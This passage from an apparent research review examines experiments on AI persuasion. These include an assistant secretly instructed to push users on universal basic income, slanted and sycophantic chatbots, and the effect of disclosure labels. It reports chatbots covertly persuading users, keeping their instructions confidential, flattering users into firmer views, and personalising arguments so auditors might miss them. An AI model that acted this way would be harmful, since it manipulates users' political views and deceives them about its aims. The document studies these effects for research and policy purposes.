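The timing favoured the overt conversation. People answered the questions immediately after it, while someone in the covert group might last have seen a remark about UBI several weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect would have lasted. In the British experiments on policy issues, 36% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the overt effect would be about 0.13 standard deviations, nearly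 four times the covert effect.

Recent exposure may have mattered for the covert group too. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation suited to a remark about UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 when the window was widened to seven days. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main results, and people who discuss money just before a survey may differ from those who don't, so this is only weak evidence that the covert effect faded quickly.

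### How often the topic came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only about a third had. For all three groups, they therefore added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and suggested economic or financial conversation topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

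The 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% of people whose conversations never mentioned UBI. If the instruction could change people's views only through a conversation that mentioned UBI, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations. That assumption is probably close to the truth, although the instruction might also have affected the assistant's other answers about jobs or taxes.

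Velez and colleagues make a similar calculation that counts people as exposed only if they encountered a clear argument for the assigned side. Some mentions of UBI did not clearly argue that side. For instance, those meant to be against UBI often began by acknowledging its benefits. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who encountered a clear argument by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 (interval 0 to 0.136). This assumes that only these clearer arguments had any effect, and that the instruction made nobody less likely to encounter one.

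Both results are less than a fifth of the overt effect, so conversations in which the topic never came up explain only a small part of the difference. The covert arguments must also have been weaker when they did appear, or their effect must have faded before the survey.

In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. But people who encountered UBI at all did so in nearly four covert conversations on average, so over eight weeks they would have read roughly 200 words about it, about as many as in a single overt conversation. This count leaves out sentences that argued the point without naming UBI, which were probably more common in the overt conversation. The same number of words may also persuade less when they come as asides, because somebody who wants help with a budget has little reason to stop and think about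 a policy the assistant mentions in passing, let alone raise an objection and read the reply.

The researchers also tested whether people with more exposure changed their views more. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to persuade them. People in the top third of predicted exposure had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on them was no larger. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message had little effect even when people received it. However, if every persuasive conversation had added the same small amount, the effect in the top third would have been only about 0.03 standard deviations larger than in the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference.

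### A slant on social media

In late July, before the main experiment, the researchers ran a side experiment to test what happens when people do discuss the topic. Unlike in the main experiment, they paid participants to talk with the assistant about social media. For each of the 4,423 people who had enrolled, they randomly instructed the assistant either to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms, or to give a balanced account. In both cases, they told the assistant to keep the instruction secret.

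The slanted version moved attitudes 0.168 standard deviations towards its position compared with the balanced version (interval 0.095 to 0.240). Three weeks later, after the researchers had removed both instructions, the effect was 0.101, about 60% of the original. By nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03 and was no longer detectable.

Most of the effect came from two questions about harm. People who had used the slanted version were less likely to agree that too much social media harms young people's mental health or that scientists consider it harmful. On the second question, the difference was still about 0.1 standard deviations eight weeks after the first measurement. An assistant that presents only one side of the research may affect what people think scientists believe for some time. The slanted version didn't necessarily make people less accurate, because the researchers' balanced instruction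 described the evidence as mixed, which made it defensible to doubt that scientists agree.

The researchers did not preregister this experiment, and its topic and comparison group differ from those of the UBI experiment, so the two effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, the experiment shows that a hidden slant can change attitudes when people are already discussing the topic.

That is in tension with Velez and colleagues' conclusion that an AI company would have to use overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect. Their overt conversation about UBI differed from the covert ones both in being devoted to the topic and in openly taking a side. The conversations about social media were also devoted to their topic, but the assistant had instructions never to present its position as one side of an argument, and it was still persuasive. A company could use the same method by waiting for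 users to bring up the topic.

### What participants noticed, and what they knew

Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12). For the overt conversation, the differences were 1.55 and 1.28. The small average differences in the covert group could mean that a few people noticed the persuasion, or that many became vaguely suspicious.

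The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it (0.11 standard deviations for each). Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion therefore has a commercial cost, because users may leave once they detect it. The evidence for this is weak because all four differences only just reached statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did. The covert group also sent about as many messages, but participants were paid for regular use, so they had a reason to stay.

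Open advocacy might put users off more than covert persuasion. The researchers took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A separate model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the original covert reply higher in 67% of cases. A company that wanted to promote a policy without losing customers might conclude that it should avoid open advocacy.

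Velez and colleagues also argue that outside auditors could catch a company doing this, because covert persuasion has to show up in what the chatbot writes. That is true, but auditors would need to see the right conversations. This assistant argued for UBI with some people and against it with others, depending on their views, so an auditor with a new account might find nothing unusual. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a report by researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that audits usually ignore how chatbots personalize their answers. For the report's own audit, just before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 Americans asked the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Asking the assistant about its instructions may not help either, since DeepSeek, unlike Grok, kept them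 confidential in the UBI researchers' tests.

All participants consented at the start. The researchers told them how long the study would last, how much it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. The disclosures described in the paper do not include the topic or the assistant's private goal. Ethics offices at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt, a category for research they consider low-risk.

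The paper doesn't mention a debriefing like the one Lin and colleagues gave voters. The planned follow-up survey might have justified delaying one, because telling people about the covert persuasion could have changed their answers, but that reason no longer applied once the researchers cancelled the survey. The small average effect is also a poor reason to leave people uninformed, since Susser and colleagues argue that influence can be manipulative because it is hidden, whatever its size.

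### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. These experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place, which a company can't do. In an earlier study that Kalla also worked on, Chen and colleagues separated receiving a message from accepting it, and the new experiment measures both. The new experiment is also better evidence than the lack of visible AI persuasion that Tadepalli points to, because it tested for an effect and had a control group.

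Overt persuasion may also have been less effective with these participants than with people who regularly take surveys. Before the launch, the researchers tested single conversations about UBI on 1,000 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. DeepSeek moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82, compared with 0.36 for the overt conversation at the end of the main experiment. But the tests differed in other ways. By the end of the main experiment, participants had answered a question about UBI every week for months, which may have made their views firmer.

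The experiment tested only one issue, UBI. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on better-known issues, since people's views on those are harder to change. Conversations would probably offer fewer openings to raise them, too. On their platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. In this respect, the choice of UBI strengthens their conclusion.

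Limiting the assistant to one brief mention per conversation weakened the persuasion. The researchers imposed the limit to avoid suspicion, and it applied even when a user was keen to discuss the policy. A company could instead allow a full argument whenever the user raised the subject, as in the social media experiment. It could also train the model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. This cautious strategy achieved little, but a less cautious one might achieve more.

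Payment could have affected the result in either direction. It kept people talking, which probably gave the assistant more chances to persuade them than in ordinary use. But someone who starts a conversation only to reach ten for the week may not read the replies closely. The consent form may also have made participants more watchful than ordinary users.

The openings are less rare near elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which found that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting was more than 5% on Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* also found that people seek more political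 information from Claude near elections.

Most people wanted information rather than a recommendation, but Anthropic found that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these, and the largest effects in Lin and colleagues' experiments were on a ballot measure. The best opportunities for covert persuasion may therefore come just before a vote, on the questions where people are easiest to persuade.

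Only about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group mentioned UBI, but 60% of the group's participants had at least one that did. Similarly, even if less than 1% of all conversations are about an election, many users may have at least one.

Another objection is that a tiny effect could matter if a company persuaded a billion people, and Velez and colleagues agree that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. One percentage point of a billion users is 10 million people. But the interval on the yes-or-no item runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the right one, which for a billion users is a range from 16 million people lost to 37 million gained.

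The 1-point estimate also comes from having the assistant argue against each user's own view. A company that wanted governments to adopt UBI could win over only the users who opposed it or were neutral, about 40% of this sample. If they moved by one point, support among all users would rise by 0.4 points. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because the covert effect seemed larger when the assistant argued for UBI (0.057 standard deviations) than against it (0.022). If the effect is real, even 0.4 points could decide a very close referendum.

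## Slanted and flattering assistants, and whether disclosure helps

An assistant can change people's minds even when nobody has told it to promote a particular policy. It may favour one political side in whatever it says, or agree with whoever is using it, which researchers call sycophancy. Researchers usually give a model instructions to create these tendencies and study them, but a developer could also produce them by accident, for example by training a model on users' ratings. Either way, the assistant doesn't state an aim that would put people on their guard, so a warning would have to come from somewhere else.

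### Assistants with a political slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans completed two tasks with GPT-3.5. In one, they used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They submitted a draft budget, received the chatbot's feedback and discussed it before deciding. The researchers randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of the chatbot, and told nobody beforehand that it might be biased.

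People generally moved towards the side their chatbot favoured, even when that side was not their own. On conservative topics, the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative version as for those who used the neutral one. In the budget task, Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

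On liberal topics, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral version also made people more favourable. Explaining an unfamiliar policy can evidently change opinions on its own. The researchers told the slanted versions which side to take on particular topics, so a slant that a model picked up in training might well have less effect.

In the budget task, all three versions used much the same persuasion techniques but emphasized different considerations. The conservative version, for example, talked more about safety and veterans' sacrifices. To spot the slant, a user would have to notice which considerations the chatbot was playing down.

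About 54% of people with a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias protected them. This evidence is weak because only about 190 people had a slanted chatbot and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed. The chatbot may have pushed some people harder, making its bias both easier to spot and more influential, which could hide a benefit of noticing.

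An AI can also influence people through the text it suggests as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favoring one side. The suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

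*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two follow-up experiments by members of the same team, with 2,582 people, on issues such as the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Suggestions that appeared as people typed had more influence than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text, so the act of writing seems to have contributed to the shift.

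### Assistants that agree with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models told the posters they were not at fault 51% of the time on average.

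Three experiments then compared people who received an affirming reply with people who received a disapproving one. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in a conflict from the forum. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The table gives the difference between affirmation and disapproval on seven-point scales, with 95% intervals.

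| Conflict | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, first experiment | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined, second experiment | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Participants still rated the affirming AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

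These differences are large, but they don't show that affirmation made anyone surer than they would have been without AI. There was no neutral group, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So part of each difference, or conceivably all of it, could come from the disapproving AI making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who became less willing to apologize may also have had no reason to apologize.

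In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with a chatbot that either validated or challenged their views, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic, cats and dogs. The validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made them more certain of those attitudes, while the challenging chatbot had the opposite effects. People also thought the validating chatbot was unbiased and the challenging one highly biased.

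In the third experiment, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, some chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts caused most of the change in how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant that doesn't flatter its users could therefore still entrench their views by giving them one-sided facts.

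### Whether agreement really makes people surer

An experiment with GPT-4 seems to contradict this. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik randomly assigned the model to reinforce, challenge or neutrally discuss people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The model reliably lowered people's confidence in their views, by about 4 percentage points, and the effect was still present 10 to 21 days later among the 1,293 adults who took part in both surveys. It raised confidence less reliably. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* seems to describe the same experiment but reports no evidence of strengthening.

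The studies agree that an AI that disagrees with people makes them less sure. *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) also found that chatbots made people's views less polarized by arguing against their most polarized ones. The studies conflict only on whether an AI that agrees makes people surer, and here the evidence is less contradictory than the titles suggest. The results from Cheng and colleagues could come partly from disapproval lowering confidence. According to a summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, and instructions to flatter or to disagree changed attitudes only some of the time.

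There are also reasons to expect a supportive AI to raise confidence less than a critical one lowers it. People who are already confident have little room to become more so. They have probably also heard the usual arguments for their own side on immigration, so a supportive AI has less new to tell them than a critical one. In a quarrel with a friend, the user may not have heard any outside opinion. That would explain why affirmation might matter more for personal conflicts than for politics, although nobody has tested the two side by side. A small increase in confidence could also have gone undetected.

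Conlon and Schwardmann ran the most direct test of whether an agreeable AI is worse than no AI. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy. Each person said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to an AI first. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that the AI would push people apart.

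An even more sycophantic version of the AI removed most of this moderating effect, but it did not leave people detectably further apart than they would have been without AI. This fits the other experiments fairly well. More flattery makes people hold on to their views more, but an ordinary assistant can still moderate those views because it mentions some things people had overlooked. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. Those in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the affirming AI, but the alternative there was an AI that told them they were wrong, so people may like agreement only up to a point.

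Few people have strong feelings about most of these decisions, so the result may not carry over to abortion or a family argument. People who had talked to the AI were also more confident that they had made the best choice, even as their choices became less extreme.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that agreement can produce false confidence even in someone who reasons perfectly from what she hears. Suppose she has to guess a rule from the numbers 2-4-6. She thinks "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and mentions the first to an AI. An agreeable AI offers 8-10-12, which fits her guess.

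By Bayes' theorem, she should compare how likely this example is under each rule. If it is ten times as likely under "up by two", her confidence in that rule should rise from 50% to 10/11, or 91%. A second such example raises it to 100/101, or 99%. But the AI picked both examples because they matched her guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the examples came from the real rule.

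The researchers tested this on 557 people with a version of the same puzzle in which the real rule was that all three numbers must be even. Among people who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5% worked it out. When an ordinary GPT-5.1 chose the examples, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose AI was set up to confirm their guesses. Checking each example for accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because every sequence that confirmed a wrong guess could also obey the real rule.

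The reasoner goes wrong only because she doesn't know how the AI picks its examples. Someone who expected the AI to agree with her would discount its agreement, and Conlon and Schwardmann think their participants did roughly this. In their experiment, less frequent users of AI moderated their choices less, as one would expect if they were less used to its flattery. This suggests that telling people about an assistant's tendencies could help them, depending on what they learn.

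### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

A warning can disclose that the speaker is an AI, that it has a slant, or that it is meant to persuade. People can know one of these without the others. For example, the American voters who talked with a campaigning chatbot knew it was an AI, but not that it was meant to promote a candidate. An assistant can also have a slant without anyone meaning it to persuade.

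Most laws and proposals concern the first kind of disclosure, which seems to make little difference to persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message GPT-4o had written about a policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average.

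Nearly everyone believed the label, including 94.6% of those who saw the AI label. Yet the AI label changed the effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0). Compared with the human label, it reduced the effect by 1.0 point, which could be chance (interval −2.9 to 0.8). Among people who believed the label, that gap was 1.8 points and narrowly missed statistical significance, so people may trust a human expert slightly more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists some studies in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, though people can rate an argument as weak and still be persuaded by it.

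In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply. Participants trusted the supposed human more than the AI, but affirmation had a similar effect on their judgement whoever they thought had written it.

Results from the debunking conversations are less consistent. Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert". This made no detectable difference to how far belief fell. However, when asked about the conversation, only 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people respond equally to humans and AIs.

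Ballot and colleagues found that their AI was more persuasive when presented as a human, whom participants considered more neutral, than when people knew it was an AI. They had expected the opposite, since a machine might seem impartial and people need not worry about losing face in front of it. They suggest that people had become warier of AI by the time of their study, or that the source matters more for health. Ballot and colleagues also removed people who doubted that they were talking with a human, while Boissin and colleagues kept such people in their main analysis.

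Other research found that people were more open to opposing arguments from an AI than from a human. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which participants all read the same argument against their own view. Those who thought an AI had written it were more willing to hear the other side and share its arguments, and felt less hostile towards its supporters. This is compatible with the result from Gallegos and colleagues, because people can be willing to listen to an argument without accepting it.

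People were this open because they thought the AI was better informed, less biased and less interested in persuading them. That last belief is false in most persuasion experiments. Labelling a chatbot only as "AI" could therefore make people less careful with it when someone has instructed it to persuade them.

### Telling people that the AI has a slant

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control makes housing more affordable. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photo of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, then tried to change each participant's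 mind.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% smaller drop (interval 16% to 40%). The share of firm believers who completely reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. People who read the strongest warning wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Both groups had a persuasive conversation, so some of the fall in each may be ordinary drift. If so, the warning removed more than 28% of the AI's real effect.

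This warning made people harder to persuade but did not improve their judgment. The AI was arguing for the view most economists hold, so the warning left more people holding the mistaken one. Politicians who call a chatbot biased could have the same effect, whether or not the accusation is fair.

Warnings did not protect users of the biased writing assistant, whether given before or after they wrote. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". This is possibly because a warning that an AI may be biased, unlike a warning that it favours the other party, doesn't tell people which way to correct for the bias. People may also find it harder to discount an argument they helped write.

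### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure in one experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy using the instructions that had been most persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The researchers used the same chatbot for everyone and changed only what people saw around it.

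| What participants saw | People | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label had almost no effect, probably because people already knew they were talking with an AI. At least 98% of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked with one, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Adding the AI's aim and instructions to the label reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who read this added information argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were no angrier and did not end the conversation early.

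Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect two days after the experiment ended. It requires providers to tell people when they are talking with an AI, but the experiment suggests that this will not make people much more resistant to a persuasive chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think a better model for chatbots is the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors but do not cover chatbots.

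However, people may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, which the full disclosure also revealed, rather than to its intent to persuade. Everybody in the experiment had been told that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even those who saw no disclosure had a good clue to its purpose. The warning in *Just the Facts* revealed the AI's aim but no instruction to hide it, and it did not substantially weaken persuasion. An honest persuader may therefore lose much less influence by stating its aim than a deceptive one would, but the comparison is only suggestive because that experiment concerned conspiracy theories rather than policies.

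Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could separate these explanations by telling one group the chatbot's aim and telling another that it had been instructed to hide its aim. They could also vary whether the chatbot's claims were true. This would test whether disclosure helps people judge what they hear, weakening false arguments more than true ones, or only makes them more suspicious, weakening both equally.

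Campaigns have little reason to volunteer a chatbot's purpose. People who saw the full disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it, while the AI label alone had neither effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosure should be compulsory and open to audit, since users would otherwise depend on whatever the campaign chose to tell them.

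## How large and lasting the effects are when compared

An AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 17 points in one experiment and moved American voters' candidate preferences by about 3 points in another. The experiments differed in who could take part and what they compared, so the gap may not mean that conspiracy believers are easier to persuade than voters.

The table shows each immediate effect in points on a 0-to-100 scale and how much of it remained later. The basic income figures were converted from a five-point scale, and the 2024 figures predate the correction.

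| Topic | Comparison group | Points | Standard deviations | Follow-up | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, first 2024 experiment | Unrelated AI chat | 16.8 | 1.15 | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Conspiracy theories, 2026 | Unrelated AI chat | 13.1 | 0.88 | None | – |
| Antisemitic theories | Unrelated AI chat | 13.1 | – | 5 weeks | About half |
| Promoting a conspiracy theory | None (change from first rating) | 13.6 | 1.19 | None | – |
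| US presidential candidates | AI for the other candidate | 2.9 | – | 41 days | About a third |
| British policies, first experiment | No persuasive conversation | 8.8 | – | 1 month | 36% |
| British policies, AI against expert humans | Unrelated AI chat | 12.9 | – | 5 to 10 months | 15% |
| HPV vaccination, ordinary chatbot | No information | 12.1 | – | 45 days | About 30% |
| Basic income, one overt conversation | Unrelated AI chat | 12 | 0.36 | None | – |
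| Basic income, eight covert weeks | Ordinary assistant | 1 | 0.034 | None | – |
| Social media, slanted assistant | Balanced assistant | – | 0.168 | 3 weeks | 60% |

### Why the headline numbers don't compare directly

The overt conversation about basic income and the one promoting a conspiracy theory moved people by similar amounts, about 12 and 14 points, but the second effect is more than three times as large in standard deviation units (1.19 versus 0.36). Nearly all of that difference comes from how much people's first ratings varied. Costello and colleagues admitted only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75, so the standard deviation of those ratings was only about 11 points (13.6 ÷ 1.19). Velez and colleagues admitted people with any view on basic income, and the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 34 points.

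Relative changes depend on the starting point, so a smaller drop in points can be a larger drop in percentage terms. In the first 2024 experiment, belief in the treatment group fell by about 18 points from an average of 84, or 21%. When an AI argued against theories that people were unsure about, belief fell by 12 points from an average of 55, or 22%.

An effect reported in "points" can be a change on an attitude scale or a change in the percentage of people who hold a view. The overt conversation about basic income moved people by about 12 points on the attitude scale, but it changed the share who would vote for $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. A modest change in attitude can move many people from "no" to "yes" if they start near the dividing line.

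The size of the effect also depends on who takes part. Debunking experiments admit only people who believe the theory, and therefore disagree with the AI. Most political experiments also include people who already agree with the AI, whose views can't move much further toward its position. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across all the conditions they tested on British policies, the average effect was 9.4 points for all participants but 15.2 points for those who had initially disagreed. The 15.2-point effect is the fairer comparison with debunking, and it falls within the range of the debunking results. On this comparison, people's views on policies were about as easy to change as their belief in conspiracy theories.

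The candidate experiment is still an exception because each AI moved people by only about 1.5 points. Americans probably held firmer views on Donald Trump than on most policies, but people with firm views have not always been much harder to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell even among the fifth of participants who were most convinced of their theory. In the second experiment, belief fell by 9.8 points relative to controls among people who considered the theory very important to their worldview, and by 14.7 points among everyone else. That difference could be due to chance.

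Voters' familiarity with the arguments about Trump might matter more than their conviction. But in *Just the Facts*, people who said they had already heard many arguments against their conspiracy theory changed their beliefs about as much as those who had not, perhaps because the AI's particular arguments were new to them.

### Pooled estimates

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Velez and colleagues cite one from the AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg. Across nine trials, debunking conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

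This is about half the effect in *Just the Facts*, but the conversations in these trials may have moved people just as far. An effect of 0.45 is about 7 points if the standard deviation was 15 points, as is typical when everyone starts out as a believer, and 13 points if it was 29. Velez and colleagues don't say which standard deviation the reviewers used, or how much the nine trials differed from one another. They contrast the 0.45 with their own covert effect of 0.034. The gap is certainly large, but it would be risky to conclude that debunking is 13 times as powerful.

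The clearest evidence on how much effects vary between studies comes from a meta-analysis of a different question, whether AI is more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

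The estimates behind that average varied widely, and chance would not explain about 76% of the variation. No single factor clearly accounted for it. The type of AI model, the format and the subject together seemed to explain 82% of the differences between studies, but a statistical model with that many factors can fit 12 estimates well by luck.

The signs of publication bias are mixed. Egger's test found that small studies reported systematically different effects from large ones (*p* = 0.018), which can indicate bias. Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many unpublished studies would be needed to make the results symmetrical, added none. Hölbling and colleagues take this to suggest a low risk of bias, which is a little generous because neither method is reliable with so few and such varied estimates. However, the smallest studies used different designs from the largest, which could explain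 the Egger's result without any bias. Journals might also be as interested in results that favor humans as in results that favor AI.

The average is also out of date. Five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, before the contests with champion debaters and professional canvassers, which the AI won. Seven of the 12 estimates concern a single written message, and nearly half of the participants were in experiments by Chen and colleagues that compared a chatbot with a video rather than with a person in conversation.

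The International Panel on the Information Environment conducted a larger meta-analysis of AI-written misinformation, covering 60 effects from 24 publications. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, participants in more recent studies found such text more accurate and credible. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that people change their minds after a conversation with AI.

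A dispute about ordinary corrections shows how much a pooled estimate depends on the data included. Chan and Albarracín combined 245 estimates from 75 studies of corrections to false beliefs about science. They found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations (interval −0.04 to 0.26) and concluded that such corrections were generally unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed this conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

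The original analysis combined two kinds of comparison. The first compares belief in a falsehood between people who received a correction and people who heard only the falsehood. The second compares people who received a correction with people who never heard the falsehood. A correction that removes half of a false belief counts as a positive effect in the first comparison and a negative one in the second, so their average can be close to zero. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) defends combining them, with a statistical adjustment for their overlap, as a way to use all the available data. The debunking experiments with AI make only the first kind of comparison, so 0.11 is probably too low a benchmark for them.

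### Other explanations for the effects

Participants may change their answers because they can tell the researchers want them to. The no-facts version of the debunking conversation is a rough test of this, because it made the desired answer just as obvious. Belief fell by only 3.8 points after that version, compared with 10.9 after the standard conversation.

If people were trying to please the researchers, announcing the AI's aim should also have increased the effect. In *Just the Facts*, the announcement made the fall in belief 1.8 points smaller, which could be chance (the interval runs from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 larger). In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut its effect by about half. These results make it unlikely that a simple wish to please explains the effect, although people may still feel obliged to concede a few points after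 losing an argument.

Regression to the mean is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out because the experiments had control groups. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 23.1% of people who started above the midpoint ended below it after the debunking conversation, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated one. Regression to the mean is a more serious problem for the estimate that a third of the candidate effect lasted.

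Uneven dropout can't explain the main debunking results either. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, counting everyone who left as unchanged reduced the effect from 13.1 points to 12.5. Even if everyone who left the debunking conversation had become completely certain of their theory, the effect would still have been more than 11 points.

Dropout is a bigger worry when the effect is small or when many more people leave one group than the other, as in the experiment after the attempt on Trump's life and the HPV trial. In long follow-ups, the comparison is usually fair if equal shares of both groups drop out, but the people who return may not be typical of everyone who started.

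Payment can also make people read arguments they would otherwise skip. The British participants usually kept talking after they had earned their money, so payment does not explain all of their attention. But it helps explain why they took part, and few people accept an invitation to talk with a persuasive chatbot outside a study.

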